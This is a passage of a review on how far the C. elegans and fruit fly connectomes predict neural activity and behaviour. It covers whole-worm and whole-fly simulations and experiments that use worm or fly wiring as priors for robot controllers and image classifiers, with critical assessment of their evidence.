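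Only 1,310 pairs, about 6%, passed a strict statistical test for a reliable response. Many of the others had too few or too variable responses for the team to decide either way, so failing the test doesn't show that a pair is unconnected. The atlas also includes indirect effects. If neuron A excites B and B excites C, stimulating A can produce a response in C without any synapse between A and C. The pairs that passed were on average 2.1 steps apart in the wiring diagram.

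The anatomy did predict some of the results. Neurons with a direct connection were more likely to respond to each other, and the likelihood fell as the shortest path between them grew longer. But a large fraction of directly connected pairs reliably showed no response. To make a fairer comparison, Randi and colleagues simulated signals travelling along every path, using synapse counts as connection strengths and gene activity to predict whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory. Across all pairs, the R² between predicted and measured responses was below zero, which means that guessing the average response for every pair would have been more accurate than using the model.

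The team next fitted the signs and strengths to the measurements, using only connections on the map. Agreement improved but remained poor. This is stronger evidence than the first comparison that the wiring is insufficient, because wrong guesses about signs and strengths can no longer explain the whole failure. It does not prove it, since the model's timing could be wrong or its neurons too simple.

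The animals are another source of uncertainty. The engineered worms crawled at 0.02 millimetres per second on the drug that switched on their light-sensitive proteins, compared with 0.15 for ordinary worms, and the team immobilised them for recording. Responses varied between trials and between worms, sometimes even in sign. The researchers also compared these responses with wiring maps from other individuals. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a review of attempts to reproduce brains in software, describes datasets with both wiring and activity from the same animal as exceptionally rare.

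Sophie Dvali, Andrew Leifer and colleagues compared the large-scale structure of the two networks in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024). They divided each network into modules, groups of neurons with many links to one another, and found that the signalling modules did not match the anatomical ones. The pharynx, the worm's feeding organ, was an exception, forming a separate module in both. The hubs, the neurons with the most links, also differed, so a designer who identifies important neurons by counting their synapses may choose the wrong ones.

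### Signals that bypass synapses

White and colleagues warned in 1986 that some peptide signals act over a distance and would not appear in electron micrographs. Randi and colleagues found a clear case of this in RID, a neuron with few, weak outgoing connections. When they stimulated it, many neurons responded, including three types, URX, ADL and AWB, for which the anatomical model predicted no response. No synapse connects RID to any of these three types. The shortest indirect paths take two or three steps and rely on single synapses that appear in only one of four individual connectomes.

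All three types have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes. When the team repeated the experiment in worms with a defective *unc-31* gene, the responses shrank or disappeared. Neurons need this gene to release neuropeptides and monoamines from their storage vesicles. The team then searched the whole atlas and found 53 pairs of neurons that responded reliably in ordinary worms and reliably failed to respond in the mutants. These pairs may communicate entirely outside synapses. More pairs probably use such signals, because the search missed those that also communicate through synapses.

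Some of the responses that depended on *unc-31* began in under a second, which was surprising because biologists had mostly studied neuropeptides as slow influences that make a neuron more or less excitable. A model in which neuropeptides act only slowly would not reproduce these responses.

Neuropeptides explain only part of the mismatch between wiring and activity. The anatomical model matched activity better in the mutants than in ordinary worms, but the match was still poor, so other omissions or errors in the model must also contribute. Diffusion may also be unusually effective in an animal 1 mm long. Larger brains also contain neuropeptides, but distance may limit how fast and how far they act.

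Biologists can add some of this signalling to the map by identifying which cells make a messenger and which have its receptor. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* used gene data to build such networks for monoamines. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues did the same for neuropeptides and predicted that AVD, a neuron involved in backward movement, would be among the most connected cells. AVD also appeared often among the 53 pairs, which supports the method. But a match between messenger and receptor shows only that a signal is possible, not how strong it is or when it occurs, so these maps share some of the synaptic map's limits.

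### Whether better models close the gap

Some recent work suggests that the gap between wiring and activity is partly a problem of analysis. In *Inferring Active Neural Circuits Using Diffusion Scores*, Kinger, Bertram and colleagues (2026) tried to infer the connections between neurons from recordings of 21 worms. Their method estimates how much one neuron's activity influences another's at a particular delay. Simpler methods can confuse delays: if neuron A affects neuron B after both 250 and 500 milliseconds, comparing only neighbouring time points mixes the two effects. Kinger and colleagues report that their inferred circuits match independent connectomes better than those from existing methods. This is evidence that wiring can be partly inferred from activity, but it doesn't show that activity can be predicted from wiring.

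Another approach is to model a smaller circuit and use more data. *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* covers a core set of neurons that control forward and backward movement. It stimulates these neurons one at a time in simulation and compares the responses with the atlas. Without stimulation, the model settles into a state that favours forward movement. Success in such a circuit would be an advance on the fit by Randi and colleagues, but a narrower one, because their comparison covered most of the head. It would depend on activity data as well as the connectome.

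Recordings of spontaneous activity often can't determine the missing values either. Zanichelli and colleagues point out that many different settings of a model can fit the same recording, and they recommend experiments that stimulate or silence chosen neurons. Randi and colleagues give some support to this advice. They tried to predict which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms. Synapse counts predicted this poorly, the simulation based on anatomy did better, and the measured responses to stimulation did best. The predictions from measured responses improved markedly when the team drove only six chosen neurons in the simulation, so how much better they did depends partly on that choice.

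### What an engineer can take from the map

An engineer can use the connectome as a mask, a table that allows a weight wherever two neurons connect and fixes all other weights at zero. The signs and strengths of the allowed weights must come from training or from further biological measurements. Even if training finds values that let the network do its task, they may differ from the worm's. Simulations of the whole worm and models of fly circuits have to fill in the same kinds of missing values.

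Choosing which part of the map to copy is also difficult. Emmons (2024), in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits*, writes that the circuits behind the worm's behaviour have not been fully described and that the functions of many neurons are unknown. Even for the touch response, researchers had to kill cells to confirm what they had inferred from the wiring.

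The mask may still be a useful inductive bias. An artificial network doesn't need to reproduce a worm's activity to control a robot well, and evolution may have left helpful structure in the pattern of connections even though the signs are missing. But the map lists possible connections, not a program an engineer could copy, so controlled training experiments are needed to show whether the mask helps.

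## Simulations of whole worm and fly nervous systems

A simulation of a nervous system tests whether known wiring, together with assumptions about how neurons and synapses work, reproduces an animal's activity or behaviour. If it doesn't, the wiring or the assumptions may be wrong. A match may come from the wiring, but it may also come from anything the modellers wrote by hand or fitted to data.

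Lifelike movement is therefore weak evidence by itself. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer et al., 2026) cites an experiment in which other researchers connected the worm's connectome to a simulated fly body. They trained a decoder to turn the worm network's activity into leg movements, and the body walked like a fly. Worms have no legs, so the decoder must have supplied most of the skill.

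Zanichelli and colleagues use "emulation" only for a model that produces an animal's outputs through the same internal causes, and "simulation" for one that merely matches the outputs. When they rated published brain models on ten dimensions, none scored highly on all of them.

### Models of the worm

OpenWorm, a community project that began in 2011, joins a model of the worm's nervous system to a model of its body. Users can choose simple neurons or detailed ones that follow the Hodgkin–Huxley equation:

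C dV/dt = I − Σ gₖ(V − Eₖ)

V is the voltage across the membrane, C is the membrane's capacity to store charge, and I is the input current. Each term in the sum is the current through one type of ion channel, a pore that lets particular ions through. The conductance gₖ measures how easily those ions pass and usually varies with the voltage, and Eₖ is the voltage at which that current stops. Experimenters have recorded from only a small subset of the worm's channels, so the OpenWorm team estimates many of these values from related channels in other species.

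The team compares simulated movement with tracking data from real worms, and simulated activity with calcium recordings. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the virtual worm can crawl but can't yet learn or navigate by chemicals or temperature. In the version they describe, signals travel from the nervous system to the body but not back, so the worm can't respond to its surroundings.

BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, adds this feedback. It reuses OpenWorm's cell shapes and body model and simulates 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, each divided into compartments less than 2 micrometres long. With 14 types of ion channel, the model has up to 136 × 14 = 1,904 maximum conductances to set, not counting the synapses. The team checked its neuron models against electrical recordings from five representative neurons and assigned values to the others by grouping neurons with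 similar functions. The simulated body has 96 muscles and zigzags towards an attractive chemical, much as a real worm does.

The team also compared the correlations between neurons in the model with those in calcium recordings. The mean squared error was 0.076, or a typical error of about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. However, the team had chosen the synapses' properties by searching for values that reproduced observed activity, so the score shows that the model can fit the data, which is a weaker result than predicting activity from the wiring. Removing the synapses and gap junctions disrupted forward movement, but removing the connections from almost any network would disrupt its output.

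OpenWorm and BAAIWorm aim to reproduce typical behaviour, so neither has a forecasting range. In *Scaling Properties for Artificial Neural Network Models of a Small Nervous System*, Simeon, Venâncio and colleagues (2024) did aim to forecast. They pooled calcium recordings of 284 worms from eight earlier studies and trained generic networks, without wiring data, to predict each neuron's activity one step (about 0.67 seconds) ahead. They trained the networks on the first half of each recording and tested them on the second half, so the test included no new worms.

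Neural activity changes little in 0.67 seconds, especially after the smoothing that Simeon and colleagues applied, so predicting no change gave a mean squared error of only 0.0354. Of the models tested, including a transformer, only the recurrent networks clearly beat this baseline. For the best design, error was proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −0.65, so doubling the data divided the error by about 1.57.

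A network can forecast further ahead by treating each prediction as its next input. Zanichelli and colleagues put the useful range at 20 to 30 steps, or up to about 20 seconds. Simeon and colleagues gave no such figure but wrote that their models fell short of long-horizon prediction. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that extending the range from 20 steps to 180, or two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms. This number fits the assumption that a forecast nine times as long needs an error nine times as small, since 9^(1/0.65) ≈ 29 and 29 times the present 284 worms is close to 8,400. The assumption is optimistic because errors can compound from step to step, and more data can't remove the noise in the recordings or reveal what the worm is about to smell or touch.

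### Why there is still no agreed working worm

The 1986 wiring diagram lacked most of the physiology a simulation needs, and the tools for measuring it arrived slowly. Researchers first used light to control the worm's neurons in 2005. Neurons are difficult to track in a body that bends and stretches, and Zanichelli and colleagues know of no recording that covers 90% of the nervous system. Electrodes can measure voltage directly, but only in one or a few cells of a dissected, immobile worm.

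Most of the worm's neurons appear to signal with graded voltages instead of spikes. A spiking neuron doesn't fire if its input stays below a threshold, but a graded neuron may pass on even a small change, so errors in a model of the worm may spread more easily. The worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed leave out neuropeptides.

Earlier modellers faced the same gaps. The Virtual C. elegans project of 2005 used machine learning to fill in missing values. Nemaload, which ran from 2011 to 2013, aimed to measure them by controlling neurons with light, but the technique was not yet mature. Data still come from many laboratories in different formats, and no single laboratory has all the necessary skills. In 2021 Stephen Larson, OpenWorm's long-time leader, called for a dedicated institute. In 2023 a group of researchers proposed measuring how every neuron responds to its inputs.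 This would take thousands of hours of experiments, but they published no budget.

There is also no agreed test of success. Simulations have been judged by whether a worm crawls, whether it finds a chemical, or whether a network predicts the next second of neural activity. Cohen and Dunkel (2026), in *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics*, write that nobody has an end-to-end model that predicts behaviour from neural activity. Their own model links recordings of 12 neurons to forward movement, reversing and turns in two directions. It can also calculate which neural activity should steer a worm along a chosen path, and future experiments could test this by stimulating the neurons. Because the model learns these links from recordings and doesn't use the connectome, even perfect predictions wouldn't show how much of the worm's behaviour follows from its wiring.

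### Models of the fly

Philip Shiu and colleagues published a model of the adult fruit fly's brain in 2024, with more than 127,400 neurons and over 50 million synapses. Shiu also co-wrote the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, whose favourable account of the model is therefore not independent. Each neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire unit:

τₘ dv/dt = v₀ − v + g

τₛ dg/dt = −g

The voltage v drifts back towards its resting value v₀ of −52 millivolts, with a time constant τₘ of 20 milliseconds. The input g raises or lowers v and fades with a time constant τₛ of 5 milliseconds. When v rises above −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. A spike that arrives through n synapses adds 0.275n millivolts to g if the sending neuron is excitatory and subtracts the same amount if it is inhibitory. A single spike would have to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire, so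 most neurons need several inputs close together in time.

The team fitted only one value, the 0.275. They chose it so that driving the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes per second made MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the fly's mouthparts, fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. They took the sign of each connection from a program that predicts each neuron's transmitter from electron micrographs. They also assumed neurons are silent at rest, left out gap junctions, and treated modulators such as dopamine as ordinary excitation.

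Despite these simplifications, 91% of 164 predictions, mostly about feeding and antennal grooming, agreed with experiments. The model predicted that a group of taste neurons called Ir94e inhibits feeding, which experiments confirmed. The grooming results are the better test because the team had calibrated the model on the feeding circuit. The percentage would be more informative with a base rate for comparison, since a model can score well by predicting no response from neurons that rarely respond. A companion study used the model to identify circuits that make a walking fly stop.

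Janne Lappalainen and colleagues (2024) used training to fill in more of the missing values. They combined maps of two parts of the fly's visual system and repeated the circuit across 721 columns, roughly as in the real system, giving about 45,000 neurons. They kept the measured synapse counts fixed, along with the signs of the connections, which came from gene activity. Training adjusted the neurons' time constants and resting voltages and the strength of each type of connection, with all neurons of one type sharing the same values. They trained the network to estimate the direction and speed of movement at every point in clips from *Sintel*, an animated film.

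A convolutional network, also trained, converted the neurons' activity into these estimates, so their accuracy may have come partly from that network, as the walking did in the worm–fly hybrid. Individual cells provide stronger evidence. Although the team trained the model on the task and not on neural recordings, its T4 and T5 cells, which detect motion in the fly, developed the directional preferences measured in experiments. Other cells came to respond selectively to increases or decreases in light, as they do in the fly. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the results depended strongly on correct signs and wiring. Later studies examined this claim with stricter null models.

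### An untrained brain and nerve cord

A simulated fly brain can't move a body without the nerve cord, which contains the motor neurons for the legs. In an October 2026 preprint, Minnick and colleagues simulated both, using a connectome from one female fly with 172,433 neurons and 35.7 million synapses. They kept every setting from Shiu's model and did no training. Before testing, they wrote down what would count as success for 15 pathways with known effects. A pathway had to carry a signal to its target, produce the expected effect, and stop working in a copy of the connectome with scrambled connections. The scrambling preserved each neuron's number of connections, as well as the sign and synapse count of its outgoing ones.

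Seven pathways passed the test. Pathways that supplied at least about 2% of a target neuron's input carried signals at some level of stimulation, while those that supplied 0.03% or less did not. Other failures suggested that the model lacked relevant biology. For example, the giant fibre, which triggers a fly's escape jump, excites a leg motor neuron largely through gap junctions. The connectome records only 13 chemical synapses between them, and the simulated signal got through only with the equivalent of 104 extra synapses on each side.

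The passes also need careful interpretation. Two of the seven were tests of steering neurons, and they passed because stimulating the neurons on one side increased the drive to the legs on that side. In the simulated body, however, this extra drive turns the fly away from that side, whereas a real fly turns towards it. The sugar pathway also passed, but MN9 stayed silent when the sugar neurons fired at 100 spikes per second and reached only 1.9 spikes per second when they fired at 200. Shiu's team had set the synaptic strength so that 100 spikes per second would drive MN9 strongly. The same setting gave a much weaker response with another fly's map, perhaps because the two projects detected synapses differently.

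Minnick and colleagues then connected the network to NeuroMechFly, a physical simulation of a fly's body, and placed the simulated fly in nine walled arenas containing 32 odour sources in total. They ran 20 simulated flies under each condition and compared them with 20 random walkers and 20 runs of a simple program that was given the locations of the sources.

| Controller | Average number of sources reached, out of 32 |
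|---|---|
| Measured wiring | 30.25 |
| Rewired copy | 5.80 |
| Measured wiring without the mushroom body, a centre for smell and learning | 3.45 |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 |
| Program that heads straight for the nearest source and stops at walls | 29.00 |

The difference between the measured and rewired networks is large, but a hand-written rule, not the wiring, set the direction of turns by comparing the odour on the left and right. The network supplied a multiplier for that rule, equal to the activity of mushroom-body neurons that promote approach minus the activity of those that promote avoidance. It also set the size of the leg movements, while a standard walking controller generated the steps. In a smaller arena with three sources, the rewired network reached an average of 0.10 sources. When the team fixed the multiplier near its normal value, the same network reached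 2.55.

The real wiring thus helped the network find odours mainly by providing a strong approach signal. In the rewired copy, the mushroom body's output neurons produced 7.5 spikes per time step, compared with 154 in the original. Rewiring may have hurt performance mainly by making the network too inactive. A stricter control would strengthen the copy's synapses until it was as active as the original and test whether it still failed.

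The network's response to odours was also unrealistic. An odour activated 68% of its Kenyon cells, the mushroom body's main neurons, compared with 5 to 10% in a real fly. Part of the error arose because the transmitter-prediction program had labelled a pair of inhibitory neurons as excitatory. Correcting the labels lowered the figure only to 42%. To reach a realistic level, the team had to reduce the output of one class of neurons to 15% of its original strength.

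This adjustment also determined whether the network could learn properly. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakened synapses from active Kenyon cells whenever a punishment signal arrived. After six training episodes, none of the 20 flies reached an odour source that all of them had reached before. But without the adjustment, flies that had received only the punishment also avoided the odour, so they hadn't learned to connect the two. In the adjusted network, flies avoided the odour only if they had received both together.

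### Why some fly circuits worked

The fly circuits that were simulated successfully mostly had short, strong pathways with known inputs and outputs. A rough neuron model can be good enough for such circuits, because a strong excitatory signal often reaches its target even if the timing or synaptic strengths are somewhat wrong. Modellers could also use predicted neurotransmitters to label nearly every fly neuron as excitatory or inhibitory. In the visual system, columns repeat, so thousands of neurons could share a small set of fitted values. Motion detection also provided a sensible training goal for the visual system, while no comparable goal exists for the whole brain.

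Differences in testing explain some of the contrast with the worm. Randi and colleagues compared their anatomical model with responses across most of the worm's head, including many pairs of neurons with weak or indirect connections. Shiu's team concentrated on two circuits that biologists already understood well. A worm model might look much better if it were tested only on the touch response, and a fly model might look much worse if it were tested on every pair of neurons. Minnick and colleagues' 2% threshold also suggests that their model is least useful for weak pathways, although the threshold's exact value depends on the chosen synaptic strength.

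### Discoveries about cells and better AI

The fly models have contributed to neuroscience by helping experimenters choose which neurons to stimulate or silence. The Ir94e prediction is one example. Minnick and colleagues also predict that the steering neurons DNa01 and DNa02 need ongoing activity in the leg circuits, because they turn the fly by reducing that activity on one side. The model will have been useful even if an experiment contradicts this prediction.

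To show that connectome-based systems contribute to AI, researchers would need evidence that one performs a task better, or with less data or energy, than a well-tuned standard system. Simeon and colleagues, Cohen and Dunkel, and Minnick and colleagues make no such claim. Zanichelli and colleagues describe tests of OpenWorm, BAAIWorm and the models by Shiu and Lappalainen, but these compare each model with an animal or, for the visual model, with the true motion in the film, not with a standard AI system. Their report mentions hopes that brain emulation could lead to AI that is easier to align with human values, but it presents them as a motive for the research.

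The NeuroMechFly team came closest to an engineering use in 2024, when it used Lappalainen's visual network to help a simulated fly follow another. This showed that the two models could work together, but not that the fly's wiring was better for the job than an ordinary vision network. Conventional training has produced more versatile movement. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning and imitation of real flies to train an artificial network that makes a simulated fly walk, fly and turn sharply in the air.

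## Learning experiments with networks built on worm circuits

In *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Embodied Control*, Bhattasali, Zador and Engel (2022) tested whether a network built on a worm circuit could learn faster or better than a standard one. They used Swimmer, the simulated chain of six links that Schmidgall and colleagues also used.

### From the swimming circuit to equations

A worm swims by sending waves of bending from head to tail. Each part of its body curves alternately towards the back (dorsal) and the belly (ventral). The circuit that produces the waves repeats along the body, and each copy contains two kinds of motor neuron, B and D. B neurons sense how far the body is bent just ahead of them and excite the muscles on the same side. They also excite D neurons, which inhibit the muscles on the opposite side, so the two sides don't pull against each other. Each part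 of the body therefore follows the bend in front of it. Oscillating neurons start the waves, and other neurons steer the head and set the speed.

Bhattasali and colleagues gave each of Swimmer's five joints one copy of this circuit. They left out the D neurons and represented their effect with a negative weight. Let q be the angle of the joint ahead, on a scale from −1 to 1, with positive values for a dorsal bend. At full speed, the equations for a joint are:

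b = f(w₁ max(q, 0)) and b′ = f(w₁ max(−q, 0))

m = f(w₂b + w₃b′) and m′ = f(w₂b′ + w₃b)

a = min(m, 1) − min(m′, 1)

Here b and m are the activities of the dorsal B neuron and muscle, b′ and m′ are those of the ventral pair, and a is the joint's acceleration. The function f can be a ReLU.

Training starts with w₁ = w₂ = 1 and w₃ = −1. If the joint ahead bends dorsally by 0.6, then b = 0.6 and b′ = 0. The dorsal muscle receives 1 × 0.6 − 1 × 0 = 0.6. The ventral muscle receives 1 × 0 − 1 × 0.6 = −0.6, which the ReLU turns into 0. The joint accelerates dorsally by 0.6 − 0 = 0.6, following the joint ahead. If w₃ were 1, both muscles would pull with strength 0.6 and the joint wouldn't accelerate.

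The first joint, at the head, has no joint in front of it, so it receives an oscillator's signal through a fourth weight. The oscillator is a square wave that drives one side for 30 time steps and then the other for 30. Before training, the controller therefore only pushes the first joint from side to side on a fixed beat and accelerates every other joint in proportion to the bend in front of it.

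### Results on Swimmer

The team trained this network with two reinforcement learning algorithms and an evolutionary one, using ten random seeds (separate runs with different random numbers). The reward rose with forward speed up to a target. For comparison, they trained dense networks of eight sizes, each with two hidden layers. The worm network earned a high reward before any training, while the dense networks needed much more practice to catch up. The final rewards were similar. The published ratios of reward to parameters imply roughly these values:

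| Network | Trained parameters | Approximate final reward |
|---|---|---|
| Worm circuit | 4 | 890 |
| Dense, 2 units per hidden layer | 74 | 450 |
| Dense, 8 units per hidden layer | 314 | 830 |
| Dense, 32 units per hidden layer | 1,994 | 930 |
| Dense, 256 units per hidden layer | 73,226 | 930 |

The worm network's 4 parameters are about 500 times fewer than the 1,994 in a dense network that performed about as well as the largest one. Comparing the worm network with the largest network, which has 73,226 parameters, gives a ratio of about 18,000 and exaggerates the saving. The worm network also needed less practice, which is a more useful advantage because practice on a real robot takes time and can be unsafe.

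The worm network's final reward was slightly lower, possibly because of how it swam. Its wide, worm-like waves turned the head away from the direction of travel, and the reward depended partly on where the head pointed.

The team also moved the trained network to longer and shorter bodies by adding or removing copies of the circuit. The resized network swam without further training and did better on longer bodies. A dense network can't be extended this way because it has a fixed number of inputs and outputs.

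Bhattasali and colleagues suggest that the design should also make it easier to debug a controller and add safety constraints, since each unit has a known role. They support this with videos of the units' activity, but they didn't test whether people could predict or correct the controller's behaviour more easily.

### Why the signs mattered

The team then removed features of the design to see which mattered. Giving every connection its own weight, instead of sharing four weights along the body, raised the number of parameters to 30 and made learning slightly less efficient. Starting with random connection strengths lowered the initial reward, but the network still learned. When the signs of the connections started at random and could change freely, the network failed to learn in the time allowed.

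The equations suggest a reason. If w₁ is negative, the ReLU sets both B neurons to 0 for every bend. A small change in any weight then leaves the joint's acceleration at 0, so a learning algorithm can't find an improvement by following the gradient or trying small random changes. With 30 separate weights, a random draw would give all of them the worm's signs about once in a billion attempts.

The team also built a dense network of the same size by filling in all the connections that the worm circuit lacks. It learned the task without fixed signs and reached a similar final reward. The team suggests that a dense network has so many overlapping pathways that some start with useful weights and signs by chance, while a sparse network has too few. If so, fixed signs helped the worm circuit learn because its wiring is sparse.

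### How much came from the worm

The experiment doesn't show that the advantage came from the worm's circuit. The designers built in the oscillator by hand and set its rhythm. Swimming is rhythmic, so a suitable rhythm is already a large part of the solution, and Bhattasali and colleagues don't describe giving the large dense networks a similar input.

They also report comparisons only with dense networks. A more informative test would include a dense network that receives the same beat, and a hand-written controller that sends a wave down the body without copying any neurons. Roboticists have long used rhythmic controllers, known as central pattern generators, for this kind of movement. If either alternative learned as quickly, the gain would come from knowing that swimming needs a travelling wave, which an engineer could work out without studying a worm.

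Schmidgall and colleagues object that this design doesn't use the worm's actual motor circuit. Their own network does, and it finished with a score of about 146 on Swimmer, compared with 96 for a dense network and 64 for a network with random sparse connections. They also built a network that kept only the circuit's numbers of neurons and synapses and its ratio of excitation to inhibition. It started at about 22, while the dense and random sparse networks started near 0, so some of the worm network's head start came from these statistics rather than the exact wiring.

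Two details weaken this evidence. Schmidgall and colleagues pretrained the initial weights for 1,000 rounds, so the early scores don't show what untrained wiring can do. They also used a genetic algorithm, which made random changes to 750 copies of the network and kept the best eight. Random changes tend to be less efficient as the number of weights grows, which may have held back the dense network. Bhattasali and colleagues used other training methods on a similar body, and their dense networks performed as well as their worm circuit.

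### A touch reflex as a robot controller

A worm's circuit could also be useful for tasks that no worm performs. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018), in *Can a Compact Neuronal Circuit Policy be Re-purposed*, started with the circuit that makes a worm move when someone taps its dish. Their version has 11 neurons and 28 synapses. The current through a chemical synapse is

I = w(E − V) / (1 + e^(−σ(U − μ)))

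where U is the sending neuron's voltage and V is the receiving neuron's. The current switches on smoothly as U rises past μ, at a rate that depends on σ. The value of E makes the synapse excitatory or inhibitory, and w sets its strength.

The team kept the wiring and the type of each synapse but trained values such as w and σ by random search, which tries a random change and keeps it if performance improves. To balance a pole on a moving cart, for example, they fed the pole's angle and the cart's position to the network's touch neurons and used its motor neurons to push the cart. Several of these researchers later developed a 19-neuron driving network with a similar overall layout.

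The circuit outperformed ten random circuits with the same numbers of neurons and synapses. It scored 866 against 138 on the pole task and 2,891 against 1,743 on Half Cheetah. But the random circuits had random signs as well as random partners, so this test can't separate the effects of the two. The Swimmer ablation suggests that wrong signs alone could prevent a small, sparse network from learning.

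A later version, *A Natural Lottery Ticket Winner* (Hasani, Lechner and colleagues, 2020), added a comparison with 40,000 randomly wired networks. The team calculated each network's maximum flow, which treats connections as pipes and measures how much could pass from the sensory neurons to a motor neuron, but didn't train the random networks on any task. The worm circuit's flow was about 15% higher than that of the least constrained random networks. The advantage fell to 12%, 3% and finally 1% as the team made the random networks follow more of the circuit's general rules, such as having no repeated connections. By this measure, the exact choice of which neurons to connect added almost nothing, though a high maximum flow doesn't guarantee good control.

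The standard networks in these papers were very small. On Half Cheetah, Hasani and colleagues' worm circuit scored 2,587 with 102 parameters, while their dense network scored 1,272 with 104. Schmidgall and colleagues found the opposite on the same kind of robot. They used a different circuit and training method, but the small size of Hasani's dense network may also explain the disagreement.

The scores for the pole task are also inconsistent. Both papers list the worm circuit at 866 in one comparison and 1,168 in another. The higher score has a standard deviation of only 22 even though one run in ten failed, so it appears to exclude failed runs, which the random circuits' average includes. The dense network succeeded in every run and scored 1,177, slightly above the worm circuit's higher score and well above its score when failures are counted.

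After training in simulation, the circuit also parked a real rover. Hasani and colleagues call its performance "reasonable" but give no success rate. They argue that people can interpret the circuit because the neuron AVA was active in right turns and AVB in left turns, but they had connected AVA to the right-turn output and AVB to the left-turn output themselves. They used correlations to measure what the other neurons contribute. Silencing a neuron and checking whether the rover still turned would give better evidence that the neuron causes turns. It would also help show whether people could safely inspect and correct such a controller.

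### Image classifiers with a worm's wiring

Recognising images is even further from what the worm's circuits do. Roberts, Yap and Prabhu (2019), in *Deep Connectomics Networks*, built an image classifier from a map of 297 neurons and 2,148 connections. Each neuron became a small convolutional block with its own trained weights, and the map determined which blocks fed into which. Signals had to flow one way, so the team numbered the neurons at random and pointed each connection from the lower number to the higher one. This discarded the real directions of the connections and much of the worm's route from sensation to movement.

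The network averaged 99% accuracy on handwritten digits (MNIST), 93% on Japanese characters and 90% on pictures of clothing. But a simple convolutional network with no graph scored 98.01% on MNIST, so the wiring could account for only a small part of that result.

Roberts and colleagues also report an MNIST result for a random small-world graph, which combines tight local clusters with a few shortcuts. In their table, they compare it with a network based on a mouse's visual cortex, not with the worm network. The mouse network scored 99.30% and the random one 99.27%, a difference of three images in 10,000. The two graphs also had different numbers of neurons.

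Roberts and colleagues' network classified MNIST digits with high accuracy, while Schmidgall and colleagues' worm network did poorly on them. These results are compatible because the two networks used the connectome very differently. Roberts and colleagues replaced each neuron with a block designed for images, whereas Schmidgall and colleagues represented each neuron as a single unit in a circuit made for movement.

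*An Artificial Neural Network for Image Classification* (2024) uses more suitable controls. It compares a network modelled on the circuits the worm uses to learn to avoid odours with one with a random circuit and one modelled on LeNet, an early convolutional network from the 1990s. However, outperforming a design that old wouldn't show an advantage over current ones.

In *ElegansNet*, Bardozzo, Terlizzi and colleagues (2023) report 99.99% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, for a worm-wired network with 107 million parameters. The best competitor they list, a transformer with 632 million parameters, scored 99.5%.

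A score of 99.99% allows only one disagreement with the labels in 10,000 images, which is suspicious because some of CIFAR-10's labels are wrong. Suppose 50 of the 10,000 labels are wrong. A network that recognised every image correctly would score 99.5%. To reach 99.99%, it would have to match at least 49 of the 50 wrong labels, which it might do if it had seen the same images and labels during training.

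Bardozzo and colleagues measured accuracy on a validation set but don't explain how they separated it from the training images. Researchers normally use a validation set to choose a network's settings and a separate test set to measure its final accuracy. If the team also used the validation set to choose settings, the reported accuracy would be too high. It would also be a poor measure of performance on new images if some images were in both the training and validation sets.

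The ElegansNet report also withholds the method used to optimise the connectome and turn it into a network, so other researchers can't rebuild the network from the report. ElegansNet outperformed 30 networks based on random graphs, although those with small-world wiring came close. Until someone reproduces the reported 99.99% result on a separate test set, it is not good evidence that worm wiring helps.

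### Larger bodies and larger connectomes

The Swimmer design has since led to controllers for animals with legs. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Quadruped Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2024) describes one based on the mammalian spinal cord. No complete connectome exists for a mammal, so the controller models groups of neurons that biologists had identified in cats and mice. For each leg, one group bends the limb and another extends it. The two groups inhibit each other, so they alternate, and connections between the legs set the gait.

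The team trained this controller in simulation on the Unitree A1, a four-legged robot with 12 joints. Over ten seeds, it ended up performing about as well as a dense network, though slightly worse on flat ground. When running over bumps, it reached its final level about 8 million time steps sooner than the dense network did. Smaller dense networks learned less well, so having few parameters doesn't fully explain the advantage.

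The spinal controller had 92 parameters, compared with 79,372 for the dense network. The 92 appears to exclude the circuit that generates the rhythm. For each pair of legs, front and back, 20 sensory signals feed two groups of neurons, which drive three joints. These connections alone account for 2 × (20 × 2 + 2 × 3) = 92 weights. The team tuned the rhythm circuit by hand and kept it fixed during training so, as on Swimmer, much of the engineering knowledge was in place before learning began.

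On the physical robot, the spinal controller walked in most trials, while the dense network fell immediately. This is stronger evidence of practical value than a simulation score. However, the team trained both without aggressive domain randomisation, a common technique that varies simulated conditions to help controllers work on real robots. A dense network trained with this technique would be a fairer comparison.

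Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion*, extended the approach to a simulated rat and controlled 31 of its 38 degrees of freedom. To control the more complex body, they added layers for reflexes, sensory processing and coordinated muscle movements, and again tuned the rhythm circuit by hand. The simulated rat learned to move at different speeds and change gait without imitating recordings of real rats. Removing particular cell types from the model reproduced gait changes known from animal experiments. They mainly aimed to study the nervous system, and they don't list a comparison with a standard network among their contributions.

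The networks have progressed from 5 joints to 12 and then 31, but each step took more design work. These are still small problems, and none of the studies shows an advantage over standard networks that grows with scale. The faster learning on bumpy ground suggests that the benefit may be greater on harder tasks, but that result comes from one robot and a few kinds of terrain.

Researchers have also begun to train networks with the wiring of a whole fly brain. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) reports that one such network learned several kinds of movement in a simulated fly. The network used the directions of the connections but not synapse counts or transmitter types, so its connections had no measured signs. Its success is consistent with the suggestion from Swimmer that fixed signs matter most in small, sparse networks.

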